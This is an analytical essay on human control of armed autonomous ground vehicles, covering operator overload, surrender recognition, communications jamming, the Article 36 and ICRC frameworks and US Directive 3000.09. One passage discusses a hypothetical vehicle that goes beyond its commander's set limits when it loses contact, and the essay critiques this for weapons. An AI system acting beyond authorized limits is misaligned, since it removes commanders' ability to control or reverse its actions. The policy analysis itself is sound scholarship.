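Another illustrative calculation shows how quickly the operator runs out of time. Each vehicle sends one request every two minutes on average, and one operator handles the requests in order. A review takes 20 seconds on average, so the operator can complete three a minute. Requests arrive at random, and review times vary randomly. The average time from request to decision, in minutes, is then 1/(3 − r), where r is the average number of requests that arrive per minute.

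| Vehicles | Requests per minute | Share of operator's time | Average time to a decision | Decisions that take over two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 50% | 40 seconds | 5% |
| 4 | 2 | 67% | 1 minute | 14% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 83% | 2 minutes | 37% |
| 6 | 3 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

With all eight vehicles from the tree-line case, four requests arrive each minute and the backlog grows by about one a minute. A vehicle might stop sending requests while it waits, in which case the queue would not grow forever. But the calculation assumes that the vehicles send requests independently, which is optimistic because vehicles that reach the same tree line together will see the same soldiers and send their requests together.

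An operator's average workload hides this problem. With four vehicles, the operator is idle a third of the time, yet a request for a 20-second review takes a minute to be answered. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robot arms, estimates that one person helping ten such robots would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages don't limit how many alerts can occur at once or how long the waits can be.

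The obvious way to clear a backlog is to review each request less carefully. If the operator spends ten seconds on each request instead of 20, six vehicles become manageable and the average time to a decision drops to 20 seconds. The growing list on the screen is enough pressure to cause this without an order. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest kind, and warns that it "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput".

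Real robot teams suggest that one person can supervise several machines if the machines rarely need help. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports on the 60-minute final of a DARPA underground competition, in which one supervisor looked after four robots. Apart from launching them, the supervisor took remote control only five times, and spent the rest of the hour watching video and reviewing reports of objects. In the last five minutes, the supervisor searched stored images for objects the robots had missed. There was time for this check because the competition involved no shooting.

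Intervening more often isn't always better. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) summarizes Robinson's search missions, in which expert operators helped by redirecting robots over difficult ground but also intervened when it was unnecessary or harmful.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, say it is impractical to set one limit on how many robots a person can manage, because the limit depends on the task, the controls and the robots' behavior. In two online studies, 34 people watched seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones and had to name the color of one that disappeared. Small changes in the number of drones between clips hardly affected accuracy. When the number rose by eight or more, people did worse than when they had already been watching that many. The studies were small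 and tested only monitoring, but an operator would face a similar jump if the enemy stopped jamming and eight video feeds came back at once.

The person supervising the machines may also have other work. Young and Kott expected the controller of a small robot squad to be a soldier who was also busy with the platoon's fighting. But they also reported experiments in which controlling the robots required a dedicated, specially trained soldier. Kott and Stump suspected that human and machine attention, more than radio bandwidth, might become the tightest limit on the future battlefield.

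### Recognizing surrender

A system can correctly identify an enemy soldier whom it would be unlawful to shoot. A soldier too badly wounded to fight wears the same uniform as the others, and his rifle may lie next to him. Software that looks for soldiers and weapons will flag him, and a tester who checks only for uniforms will count that as a success. Low error rates in recognizing soldiers therefore don't show that a system can recognize people who are out of the fight.

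A camera may have to be close to a wounded soldier, or watch him over time, to show whether he can still fight. A camera in the ditch sees his helmet and shoulder, while one on the other side would see the bandage on his leg. Surrender is even harder to judge from a single picture because it is a change in what someone is doing. A soldier lowers his rifle, lets go of it and raises his hands. A cropped image may show him before he lets go, or while a tree trunk hides his hands.

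Delay makes this worse. In the illustrative queue with five vehicles, the decision arrives on average two minutes after the vehicle sends its picture, and a soldier can surrender in seconds. An operator relying on the original picture may approve an attack on someone who has since surrendered. Live video at the moment of approval would largely solve this problem, but a jammed network may not have the bandwidth for it.

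A soldier who wants to surrender also needs to know what the other side will accept as surrender. In the Ukrainian capture of July 2025, people were watching through the machines' cameras, so a message on cardboard worked. The soldiers in the tree line can't tell whether anyone is watching through the eight vehicles' cameras or whether walking toward one will look like an attack. An army could program its vehicles to hold fire at raised hands or a white cloth, and publicize the signal. Enemies might fake the signal, which the law forbids, but an army can more readily risk a vehicle than a soldier on a false surrender. Once the vehicles hold fire, someone must still disarm the prisoners and treat the wounded man, which a vehicle with a machine gun can't do.

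### When the link fails

If the enemy jams the link when the vehicles are halfway across the field, as in the original case, the vehicles can halt, withdraw, or act on the authority the commander gave them earlier.

If jammed vehicles halt or withdraw, the enemy can stop the attack with a jammer, though vehicles that withdraw may regain contact. If they continue, their authority is based on what the commander knew before the jamming, which did not include the farmer or the wounded soldier. The commander has a duty to call off an attack on learning that it would hit the wrong people, but can't learn this or send the order while the vehicles are jammed.

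Hepworth and colleagues make a case for continuing when a vehicle cannot reach its commander. In their evacuation story, the commander tells the UGV to report any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent, and the vehicle's message does not get through at first. The vehicle goes ahead because the commander's broader purpose was to save a soldier's life without delay. The message reaches the commander partway through the detour, and the commander approves. Hepworth and colleagues compare the vehicle's behavior to what people would expect of a human subordinate.

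Their argument is convincing for the detour, which the commander could still have reversed when the message arrived. It doesn't apply to a shot, because no later decision can undo a death. Knowing the broader purpose also helps less in the tree line. "Save this soldier" rules out most bad choices for an ambulance, but "clear the trees" doesn't specify which of the people there the vehicles may shoot.

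The vehicles could keep moving without firing. This protects the farmer from their guns, but it brings the vehicles closer to the enemy soldiers and may provoke the fight that the rule was meant to postpone. If the link then returns, the operator finds several vehicles under fire and must handle a screen full of urgent requests without having seen how the situation developed.

A vehicle that has lost contact also can't receive new orders. Young and Kott note that a commander can change robots' rules of engagement much faster than soldiers', but this is an advantage only while the robots can receive the change. A vehicle that lost contact before a cease-fire would still be following the earlier rules.

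### What design can do, and what it costs

Designers can reduce the number of requests by making the software more selective. Suppose, again for illustration, that a stricter setting finds 80 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. The operator gets about 26 alarms instead of 68, and 62 percent are right. But the software misses four targets instead of one, and those four can shoot at the vehicles. Designers can also have the software send people the most doubtful or dangerous cases first. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) describes a method called Fleet-DAgger that does this for robots in trouble, but it assumes that supervisors can switch between robots instantly and ignores network delays.

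Forced pauses protect the quality of each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that people record their own judgment before they see the software's, give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and have a sample of their agreements audited. These are sensible rules for a targeting screen. In the illustrative queue, however, adding ten seconds to each review cuts the operator's capacity to two requests a minute. Four vehicles overload the operator, and even three wait two minutes on average. The army can add a second operator and assign four vehicles to each, which brings the average wait back to a minute with 20-second reviews but gives up some of the staff savings expected from autonomy.

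An operator can also have more choices than yes and no. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people supervised a drone and chose from the available actions to keep it from crashing. Among the groups with more than one action available, having more options did not significantly reduce accuracy. An operator at the tree line might order a vehicle to back off, or to look again from the right before repeating its request. A second look could reveal the tractor or the bandage, but it would take time and expose the vehicle while it moved.

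Commanders can designate areas where vehicles may observe but not shoot, such as a farm track or the ground around a house. This works only where somebody knows or suspects that civilians are present, and an enemy who discovers the boundary can fire from inside the area.

The vehicles can store those boundaries, along with a rule to hold fire unless a person has approved the specific target within, for example, the last 30 seconds, so both restrictions keep working when the link fails. But a jammed platoon can't shoot back, and the commander may lose all eight vehicles without learning who was in the trees.

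## What would meaningful human control require of a ground force?

An operator who approves a shot after seeing only one cropped picture follows the rule that a person must approve every shot, but may control very little. Campaigners added the word "meaningful" to "human control" to rule out such approval. The phrase goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from Article 36, a British organization that works on legal controls over weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini note in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that earlier documents had mentioned human control, but they credit Article 36 with putting it at the center of the debate.

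The paper responded to a contradiction in British policy. In March 2013, a minister told Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described a drone that looks for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and called it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensor data. The ministry thought this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. Article 36 pointed out that a person always sets some parameters of a mission, so if that counted as human control, the minister's promise would not rule out any weapon. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it.

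Article 36 proposed three requirements:

- Information: the operator and the planners know the context of the target area, why the system suggested a particular object, what the mission is for, and what the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects will be.
- Action: a person does something positive to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

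These requirements apply to each "individual attack". One attack may include several targets, but Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need a timely look at the target and its surroundings. By this standard, the order to clear the tree line covers several attacks, because the armed soldiers, the wounded man and the farmer each need a separate look, even though an officer might call it one attack.

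### Limits set before the attack

The ICRC starts from the legal duties of whoever sends the weapon. Because that person doesn't know whom or what it will strike, they have to judge every possible strike in advance, over the whole area and the whole time the weapon is active. They also have to allow for foreseeable changes between activation and strike. Nobody can do this for a weapon that might meet anything, so the ICRC wants a treaty to reduce what it can meet. Its limits cover:

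- targets, for example by allowing only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and radars
- the area, duration and scale of use
- situations, so that armed forces use the weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- supervision by someone who can intervene in time and switch the weapon off, with self-destruction or self-neutralization where necessary

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It is particularly concerned about machine learning that changes how a weapon works after someone activates it. Banning such learning in weapons would rule out arming the continually learning vehicles that Kott and Stump hoped for.

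Armed forces already work within most of these limits. According to the ICRC, they generally use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians and sometimes behind barriers. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time, with mines the main exception.

A maneuver force would depart from this practice because it moves. A fixed gun with a range of one kilometer covers about 3 square kilometers. If the gun is on a vehicle that may go anywhere within two kilometers of its starting point, it can reach about 28 square kilometers, nine times as much ground, and the commander must be able to judge a strike anywhere in that area.

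Ground forces also attack many objects that are military targets only because of how someone is using them. A barn is a lawful target while soldiers are firing from it, and may stop being one when they leave. The ICRC thinks generalized target profiles are a poor fit for such objects because their status depends on context.

The ICRC's limits apply only to weapons that select targets and apply force themselves, so its paper barely addresses the operator with a cropped picture. The ordinary law of attack still binds that operator. But the ICRC's limits would not prevent the loss of control that Enemark warns about in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to the British Parliament, where giving AI more of a weapon's functions, even if not all, might reduce human control to a morally unacceptable level.

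### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) take their account of control from the philosophy of free will. They build on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A powerful drug may stop someone from responding to reasons, and a brainwashed person may respond to reasons that are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people around it as one such process, and say it must meet two conditions, tracking and tracing.

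Tracking means that the system's behavior changes when the relevant human reasons or facts change. The idea is adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A method for telling whether children are at a target tracks their presence if it would report children when they were there and would not when they weren't. A system can fail to track a fact even while giving correct answers, because it may give them for the wrong reason. For example, software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies did well, but someone noticed that it was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

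This suggests a test for the tree-line vehicles. Testers would change one fact that matters about a soldier whom the software correctly flags, and see whether the vehicle changes what it does. If he drops his rifle and raises his hands, or if a wound leaves him defenseless, the vehicle should hold its fire.

Tracing requires at least one person among those who design or use the system to understand both what it can do, including its possible effects, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a machine's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the machine. Nobody in this example meets the condition, because each person has only half of the required understanding.

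The person need not be present when the weapon fires. We blame a drunk driver for an accident because of the earlier choice to drink, and in the same way a commander's control can reach forward to a shot fired after the link fails. But the commander must have known, when giving the order, what the vehicles were likely to do. This is a lot to know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon:

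- its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that people operate, and whether civilians may be nearby
- whether it can comply with the law in that particular place
- whether the mission may need closer supervision
- whether the staff could switch it off immediately
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over
- how well its operators are trained

They doubt that commanders will manage all this just because official procedures require it. A platoon commander has less time and fewer staff than a general.

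In 2018 they judged that a robot able to start an attack without supervision, in surroundings as unstructured as a modern battlefield, would not be under meaningful human control. They left open that later weapons might be, if people confined them to suitable operations. Changing the surroundings can also help, just as separate lanes would keep a self-driving car away from cyclists it can't handle. The ICRC's restriction to places without civilians works similarly.

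Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept an odd consequence of the two conditions. If a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the law and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, the weapon is under meaningful human control because it is doing what the commander wants, and the commander is guilty. So a commander who doesn't care whether the vehicles shoot the wounded man may have meaningful control over them, while one who wrongly believes they will spare him does not. That makes sense for assigning blame, but it doesn't protect the wounded man, so an army that adopted these conditions would still need a separate rule about whom its vehicles may shoot.

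### Control across the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof thinks the debate focuses too much on the operator and the moment of firing. Her research draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 people who work in targeting. In a 2018 post on an ICRC blog, which gives her own views, she follows an F-16 pilot who has to bomb a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night.

Before takeoff, other people identify the compound, check that it is a lawful target, estimate the harm to civilians and recommend a weapon. The pilot receives their results and the coordinates. From then on, the pilot's job is mostly navigation. The aircraft's computer indicates when to release the bomb, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyze the law.

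If we look only at the pilot, this comes close to pressing a button when a computer prompts it. Ekelhof argues that we should instead ask whether the whole military organization controls the critical decisions. She calls this distributed control, because different people exercise it at different stages. Ekelhof (2018) therefore argues in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that targeting practice should be the core of any analysis of human control. Roorda (2015) had already concluded in *NATO's Targeting Process* that weapons could lawfully perform targeting tasks without direct human input in many situations, if a state followed steps like NATO's and people still decided when and how to use the weapons.

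The F-16 case is convincing because the compound stays in place and the staff have time to study it, whereas the people in the tree line move and nobody has studied them. Attacking them is closer to what armed forces call dynamic targeting, in which a force finds targets during the operation and works through six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Pilots on such missions may know very little about the target, but a person still approves it. In the platoon that has lost its link, the staff's last decision would have been which field to cross, and the vehicles would perform every step from finding to engaging.

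Contrary to Roorda, Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control while the weapon is in use. This seems too strict for the compound, although civilians could arrive after the staff finish their estimate. It seems right for the tree line, because the facts that matter most, such as a soldier's surrender, may arise only after planning ends.

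### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". Kate Devitt introduced the term in 2023 for a scheme modeled on advance care directives, in which patients write down what treatment they would accept if they became unable to say. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, with the machine as the subordinate. The commander states the purpose and limits, assigns roles, and monitors progress.

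Critics object that meaningful human control depends on a communications link the enemy can attack, gives up the speed that autonomy offers, and doesn't match how armed forces assign responsibility, which is through command.

In the evacuation scenario, the commander limits the length of detours and also requires the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed and to report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. The vehicle repeats the mission back. On the way, it raises more dust than expected and slows down, which delays it by 2 or 3 percent. Because this is within its limits, the vehicle acts first and only informs the commander.

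The detour around the fallen tree exceeds the vehicle's limits, but the vehicle takes it anyway when it can't reach the commander. Hepworth and colleagues describe this as a "failsafe-mode action at a higher level of autonomy", which means that losing contact gives the vehicle more authority. That is reasonable for an ambulance, since waiting could kill the patient. But an armed vehicle with the same design, ordered to fire only into the tree line, could lose its link and fire on the farm beyond because it calculated that this also served the commander's purpose. The safer design for weapons reduces what the vehicle may do when it loses contact.

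The scenario is also fictional, which limits what it can prove. In 2020 Robert Bunker assessed which principles of mission command a machine could meet. He answered "no" for mutual trust and "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues keep the "no" but change the other four to "yes", with qualifications for shared understanding and initiative. They cite recent advances in AI, but they draw much of their case from a story in which they decided that the vehicle would understand its orders. The story shows that the idea is coherent, but not that a real vehicle would interpret an order correctly.

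Hepworth and colleagues say their model applies to all military AI, including autonomous weapons, and they list "intent to harm" first among the things that set military robots apart, but they don't work through an attack. The limits in the evacuation are ones a vehicle can measure or estimate, such as travel time and exposure. An order to attack can include similar limits, such as a boundary, a time window, a number of rounds or a type of tank, and the model can handle those. But a vehicle can't use a percentage to determine whether a man behind a log is still fighting, or how much harm to a farm would be excessive. A person would have to make those judgments, or software that nobody has shown to be capable of them.

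### Objections to the standard

Many critics complain that the phrase "meaningful human control" is vague. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observes that people soon dropped Article 36's words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over weapon systems, over the critical functions or over each attack. Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) says that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Even the fairly precise tracking and tracing framework needed more work. Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) set out to resolve an ambiguity in it so that designers could use it.

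Defenders can reply that the law of war already relies on open terms such as "feasible" and "excessive", which become more precise as people apply them. Article 36 also asked governments to spell out what they meant. I think the objection still holds until they do. The British minister's promise of "human control" was compatible with a doctrine note that included the possibility of a drone firing on its own, and adding "meaningful" does not prevent that from happening again.

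Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* objects that the information requirement adds nothing, since existing law already requires commanders to have such information. But the Ministry of Defence had read existing law as permitting a drone to fire without anyone's approval. Article 36 argued that this reading was a reason to write the requirement down, because existing rules do not explicitly require meaningful human control of every attack.

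Another objection is that the standard is stricter for machines than for existing weapons. The F-16 pilot knows less about the target than many drone operators do, and a crewed platoon might fire a machine gun into a tree line without seeing a farmer there. Ekelhof adds that new rules based on a misunderstanding of current practice could weaken existing law.

The crewed platoon is a better example than the pilot, because other people had examined the pilot's compound and chosen it. The platoon shows that human control doesn't guarantee the farmer's safety. But a soldier who sees him running can stop shooting at once, without messaging anyone. A standard for machines can fairly require an equivalent safeguard, even though soldiers sometimes fail to stop.

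The objection about speed applies mainly to requiring approval for every shot. Modern War Institute argues that requiring authorization gives up one of autonomy's benefits, removing slower human thinking from the attack. Grounded Curiosity answers that designers may need to build these systems to work at human speed. Working at that speed would be a real disadvantage in a close fight, but the standard doesn't require it everywhere. The ICRC's limits allow a supervised system to shoot down a rocket before anyone could approve the shot, and tracing allows a person to exercise control long before the weapon fires.

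### The tree-line platoon under each account

Suppose the army could send the platoon in one of three ways. In the first, an operator approves every shot. In the second, the vehicles fire by themselves while an operator watches and can veto. In the third, the vehicles receive a mission order and operate with no communications link. The table applies each account to all three.

| Account | Every shot approved | Supervision with a veto | Mission order, no link |
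|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Limits don't apply, because a person picks each target; ordinary legal duties do | Fails, because the weapon targets people | Fails, because it targets people and nobody supervises it |
| Tracking | Passes if the operator can see what matters, such as a wound | Passes if the operator notices in time to stop the shot | Fails if the commander wants to spare the wounded and the software can't recognize them |
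| Tracing | Passes if the operator or commander understands the system and accepts responsibility | The same | Passes if the commander understood beforehand what the vehicles might do and accepted responsibility |
| Distributed control | Depends on the planning as well as the approval | Depends on the planning as well as the veto | Probably fails, because nobody at any stage examined the people in the trees |
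| Human command | Acceptable, but gives up much of autonomy's advantage | Acceptable, but depends on a link | Acceptable if the order's limits are adequate for an attack, which nobody has shown |

The ICRC would not class the platoon as an autonomous weapon if an operator must approve each shot, but if the operator can only veto shots, the platoon belongs to a class that the ICRC wants to ban. For tracking, approval and a veto differ in degree. An operator who can veto shots from a single vehicle, with a clear live picture, may respond to the facts better than one who approves requests from eight vehicles and is tired or inclined to trust the software. The ICRC's approach has the advantage of drawing the clear line that a law needs, but an army can comply with such a law and still have an operator who knows almost nothing about the target.

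The accounts also disagree about whose control counts. The ICRC places the legal judgment with the people who plan, decide on and carry out the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition allows the relevant reasons to belong to a designer or even a legislator. That could help in the tree line, because vehicles programmed to hold fire at raised hands would still act on the programmer's reason when the link is down. But the programmer doesn't know the circumstances of this attack, and for the ICRC a rule written in advance can't replace a judgment about them.

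Hepworth and colleagues also differ from the ICRC over unpredictability. They accept that people may not always be able to predict what the machine will do, and hope to shape its choices through constraints. The ICRC would ban a weapon whose users can't sufficiently predict its effects. Tight enough constraints might satisfy both, but they would take away much of the freedom that makes mission command attractive.

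The third version looks much better against different targets. Suppose the vehicles carry anti-tank missiles, everyone except the enemy has left the valley, and the order allows attacks only on tanks, on one road, for 20 minutes. The staff can study the road beforehand, the vehicles can measure most of the limits, and the target is military by nature. The software would still have to tell the enemy's tanks from friendly ones. The ICRC would still want a person able to intervene, with good reason, because a tank crew could surrender within minutes and the time limit alone wouldn't stop the attack until the 20 minutes were over.

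## What do military rules and doctrine require?

The US government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control". Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that revised the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the US objects to the phrase because it implies more supervision than many guided weapons already in service receive.

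### What the directive asks of people and machines

Neither version of the directive explains what makes a level of judgment "appropriate". The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 text again left this out, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. One defense official had described the revision as "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). A flexible word is defensible, since a gun that shoots down missiles needs less supervision than a tank in a village, but it also lets an official call almost any arrangement appropriate.

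The Department of Defense applies the standard to design, so engineers must build a weapon that commanders and operators *can* exercise judgment over. A separate paragraph requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapon to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Neither paragraph specifies how much a commander must know about a tree line before sending armed vehicles into it, or how long an operator must look at a picture.

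The requirements for the operator's screen are more concrete. A trained operator must be able to understand the screen easily, see which actions are theirs and which are the machine's, follow the system's status, and turn its functions on and off. The stated purpose is to let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets. But a screen could meet these requirements and still show only a cropped picture, because the requirements cover the state of the weapon and not what is standing next to the target.

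For a ground force, the most useful rule may be the one on limits. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. Suppose the commander in the tree-line case had set a boundary behind the trees and a limit of 30 minutes. A vehicle about to cross the boundary with its link jammed could not ask an operator, so it would have to stop. But this rule doesn't require a vehicle that is still within its limits to stop just because the link has failed.

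The directive also defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including civilian harm beyond what the law allows. Shooting the farmer would count. Shooting the wounded soldier should also count if the commander meant the order to spare the wounded, but a tester who looks only for harm to civilians and friendly troops would miss that mistake. Designers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, and the department adds that this does not mean never attacking. A vehicle programmed to hold fire whenever there is any uncertainty about a target would therefore go further than the directive requires.

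These rules bind only one department. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

### Why officials speak of a human in the loop

The directive does not contain the words "human in the loop." Horowitz says his colleagues left them out intentionally, and *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, had already noted their absence from the 2012 version. The directive also doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon. Atherton got this wrong in 2018, and senior officials make the same mistake.

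Horowitz blames the confusion partly on the word "loop", which can refer to a single shot or to a whole operation. A person is always in the loop for the operation, because someone has to authorize it and send the force, but there may be nobody in the loop for a particular shot. He would drop the loop terms and talk about the people responsible for using force.

Horowitz's examples show what the department can accept as human judgment. The Phalanx gun has protected Navy ships from missiles since 1980, and a person normally controls it. When the operator faces too many threats to handle, he or she switches the gun to an automatic mode that picks and shoots targets itself. A commander has authorized the gun's use, and the operator has decided when to switch modes. Horowitz also imagines a pilot launching an air-to-air missile that has no radio contact and uses its own image recognition to find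 an enemy aircraft. Nobody can call the missile back, but a commander approved the attack and a pilot chose to launch.

This reasoning is convincing for the missile because it flies only briefly and searches a patch of sky where there is little except aircraft, so a commander can know most of what matters before launch. Horowitz admits that an autonomous tank is a harder case, since it could meet so many different situations and targets. He expects such a tank to have a narrower mission and a lot of human oversight unless AI advances substantially. He also thinks it is easier to show that software can reliably attack ships or planes than to show that it can decide whether a particular person is a combatant, which the tree-line platoon has to do.

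### Senior review and the exemptions

The directive's main safeguard is a pair of extra reviews by senior officials. Three must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces put it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

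Laboratory work, prototypes and experiments can go ahead without this approval. The Fort Knox trial would not have needed it even if the robots had picked their own targets. The Department of Defense also exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous ones
- operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed vehicles, or installations with people in them, by intercepting urgent or overwhelming attacks, as long as the targets are equipment
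- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming a drone

The department added the exemption for uncrewed vehicles in 2023, and it matters most for UGVs. A UGV-mounted gun that shoots down incoming rockets or drones while an operator watches needs no senior approval. The exemption does not cover shooting back at whoever launched the rocket, because that target is a person. Kott and Stump had left that case open.

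The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is worded more loosely than the one for crewed vehicles, which covers only "local defense" against attacks that leave little time or come in large numbers. The department repeated neither condition for uncrewed vehicles. An army could therefore argue that a UGV is defending itself when it destroys an enemy armored vehicle a kilometer away that has not yet fired. An armored vehicle counts as equipment even with a crew inside, so under that reading an exempt weapon could kill people. Officials may well read the exemption more narrowly, but the text doesn't require them to.

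Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and officials must document why the exemption applies. For weapons that aren't exempt, the senior officials check whether people can exercise judgment in each weapon's planned use, whether it stays within its limits, and whether its design accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target. Before a weapon enters service, they also want evidence of testing under realistic conditions with an enemy trying to defeat it, trained operators, and a way to monitor changes that could cause failures.

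The directive affects new ground vehicles most directly through its testing requirements. DARPA's RACER software can learn new terrain in a day, but the department requires testers to check later software changes for damage to critical safety features. A weapon whose algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved version needs a new senior review, though the directive doesn't define how large a change that is. The directive also requires tests to confirm that a weapon's software can be reprogrammed rapidly. The department therefore wants updates to be both fast and carefully checked, but a unit in combat will want them before the checks are finished.

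The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. A waiver doesn't remove the general duty to test or the standard of human judgment, and it can't suspend the law of war. Still, an army that is losing vehicles to jamming could plausibly claim an urgent need for weapons that keep firing without a communications link.

Outsiders can't tell how strict this review is. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no program had met the criteria, or the department had waived the review for any that did. Horowitz describes the review as a simple checklist of requirements every weapon should meet anyway. That makes it less of an obstacle than officers fear, and a weaker independent safeguard than worried readers might hope.

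### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the US armed forces decide what to attack. The document is unclassified but unpublished. Bloomberg News obtained it and reported on it in June, in an article that also ran on NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to Bloomberg, a new chapter describes an expected move from the current practice, in which a person initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

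This changes expectations more than rules. The chapter is about the future of targeting, and "may require" does not authorize anything. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", although it doesn't supply any. But doctrine influences what staffs practice and what they ask industry to build. A staff that expects machines to initiate attacks has less reason to train enough people to examine each attack.

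A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Both statements can be consistent with the new chapter, because they describe current practice and the chapter is about the future. But they are narrower than they sound. If "critical operational decisions" means decisions about the operation, the commander meets the first standard by ordering the platoon toward the trees, before any vehicle moves. The second statement is true only if the official didn't count the Phalanx gun as AI, since Phalanx selects and strikes targets in its automatic mode.

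On September 16, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She doubted that someone supervising several systems would recognize a wrong recommendation in time to stop the harm. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate should focus less on how autonomous a system is and more on how it fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterward. His questions would apply to the tree-line vehicles whether or not an operator approves each shot.

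### The order to update the directive

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on June 5, 2026. The White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to issue it within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. The update must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit a general policy of adopting AI faster.

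The memorandum requires the AI systems to be "controllable", but it doesn't require a person to approve attacks. It defines "controllable" as being able to monitor what a system does and take corrective action as needed. Ground vehicles would struggle to meet this rule if it were applied strictly, because nobody can monitor or correct a platoon that has lost its link. But "as needed" leaves room to argue that correction before or after the mission is enough.

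The memorandum also forbids arrangements that would let a company stop the armed forces from using an AI system they depend on. Bloomberg reports that the department had a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which said its technology wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The department therefore wants to set such limits itself rather than leave them to its suppliers, which makes the directive's wording more important.

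The 2023 directive may still be in force, or the department may have updated it without making the new version public. On September 16, almost two weeks after the deadline for the update, Military Times still described the 2023 directive as the department's policy.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the department should update its definitions but doesn't need to replace them. He starts from the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Updating the word "selected" could help ground forces, because a weapon whose operator selects every target skips the senior review. The directive doesn't specify what the operator has to know about the target, so a glance at a picture can count as selecting it. If the definition required the operator to see the target's surroundings, or be able to check the software's label, it would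 be harder for a weapon to skip the review. Existing weapons would also come under review, which the department would resist.

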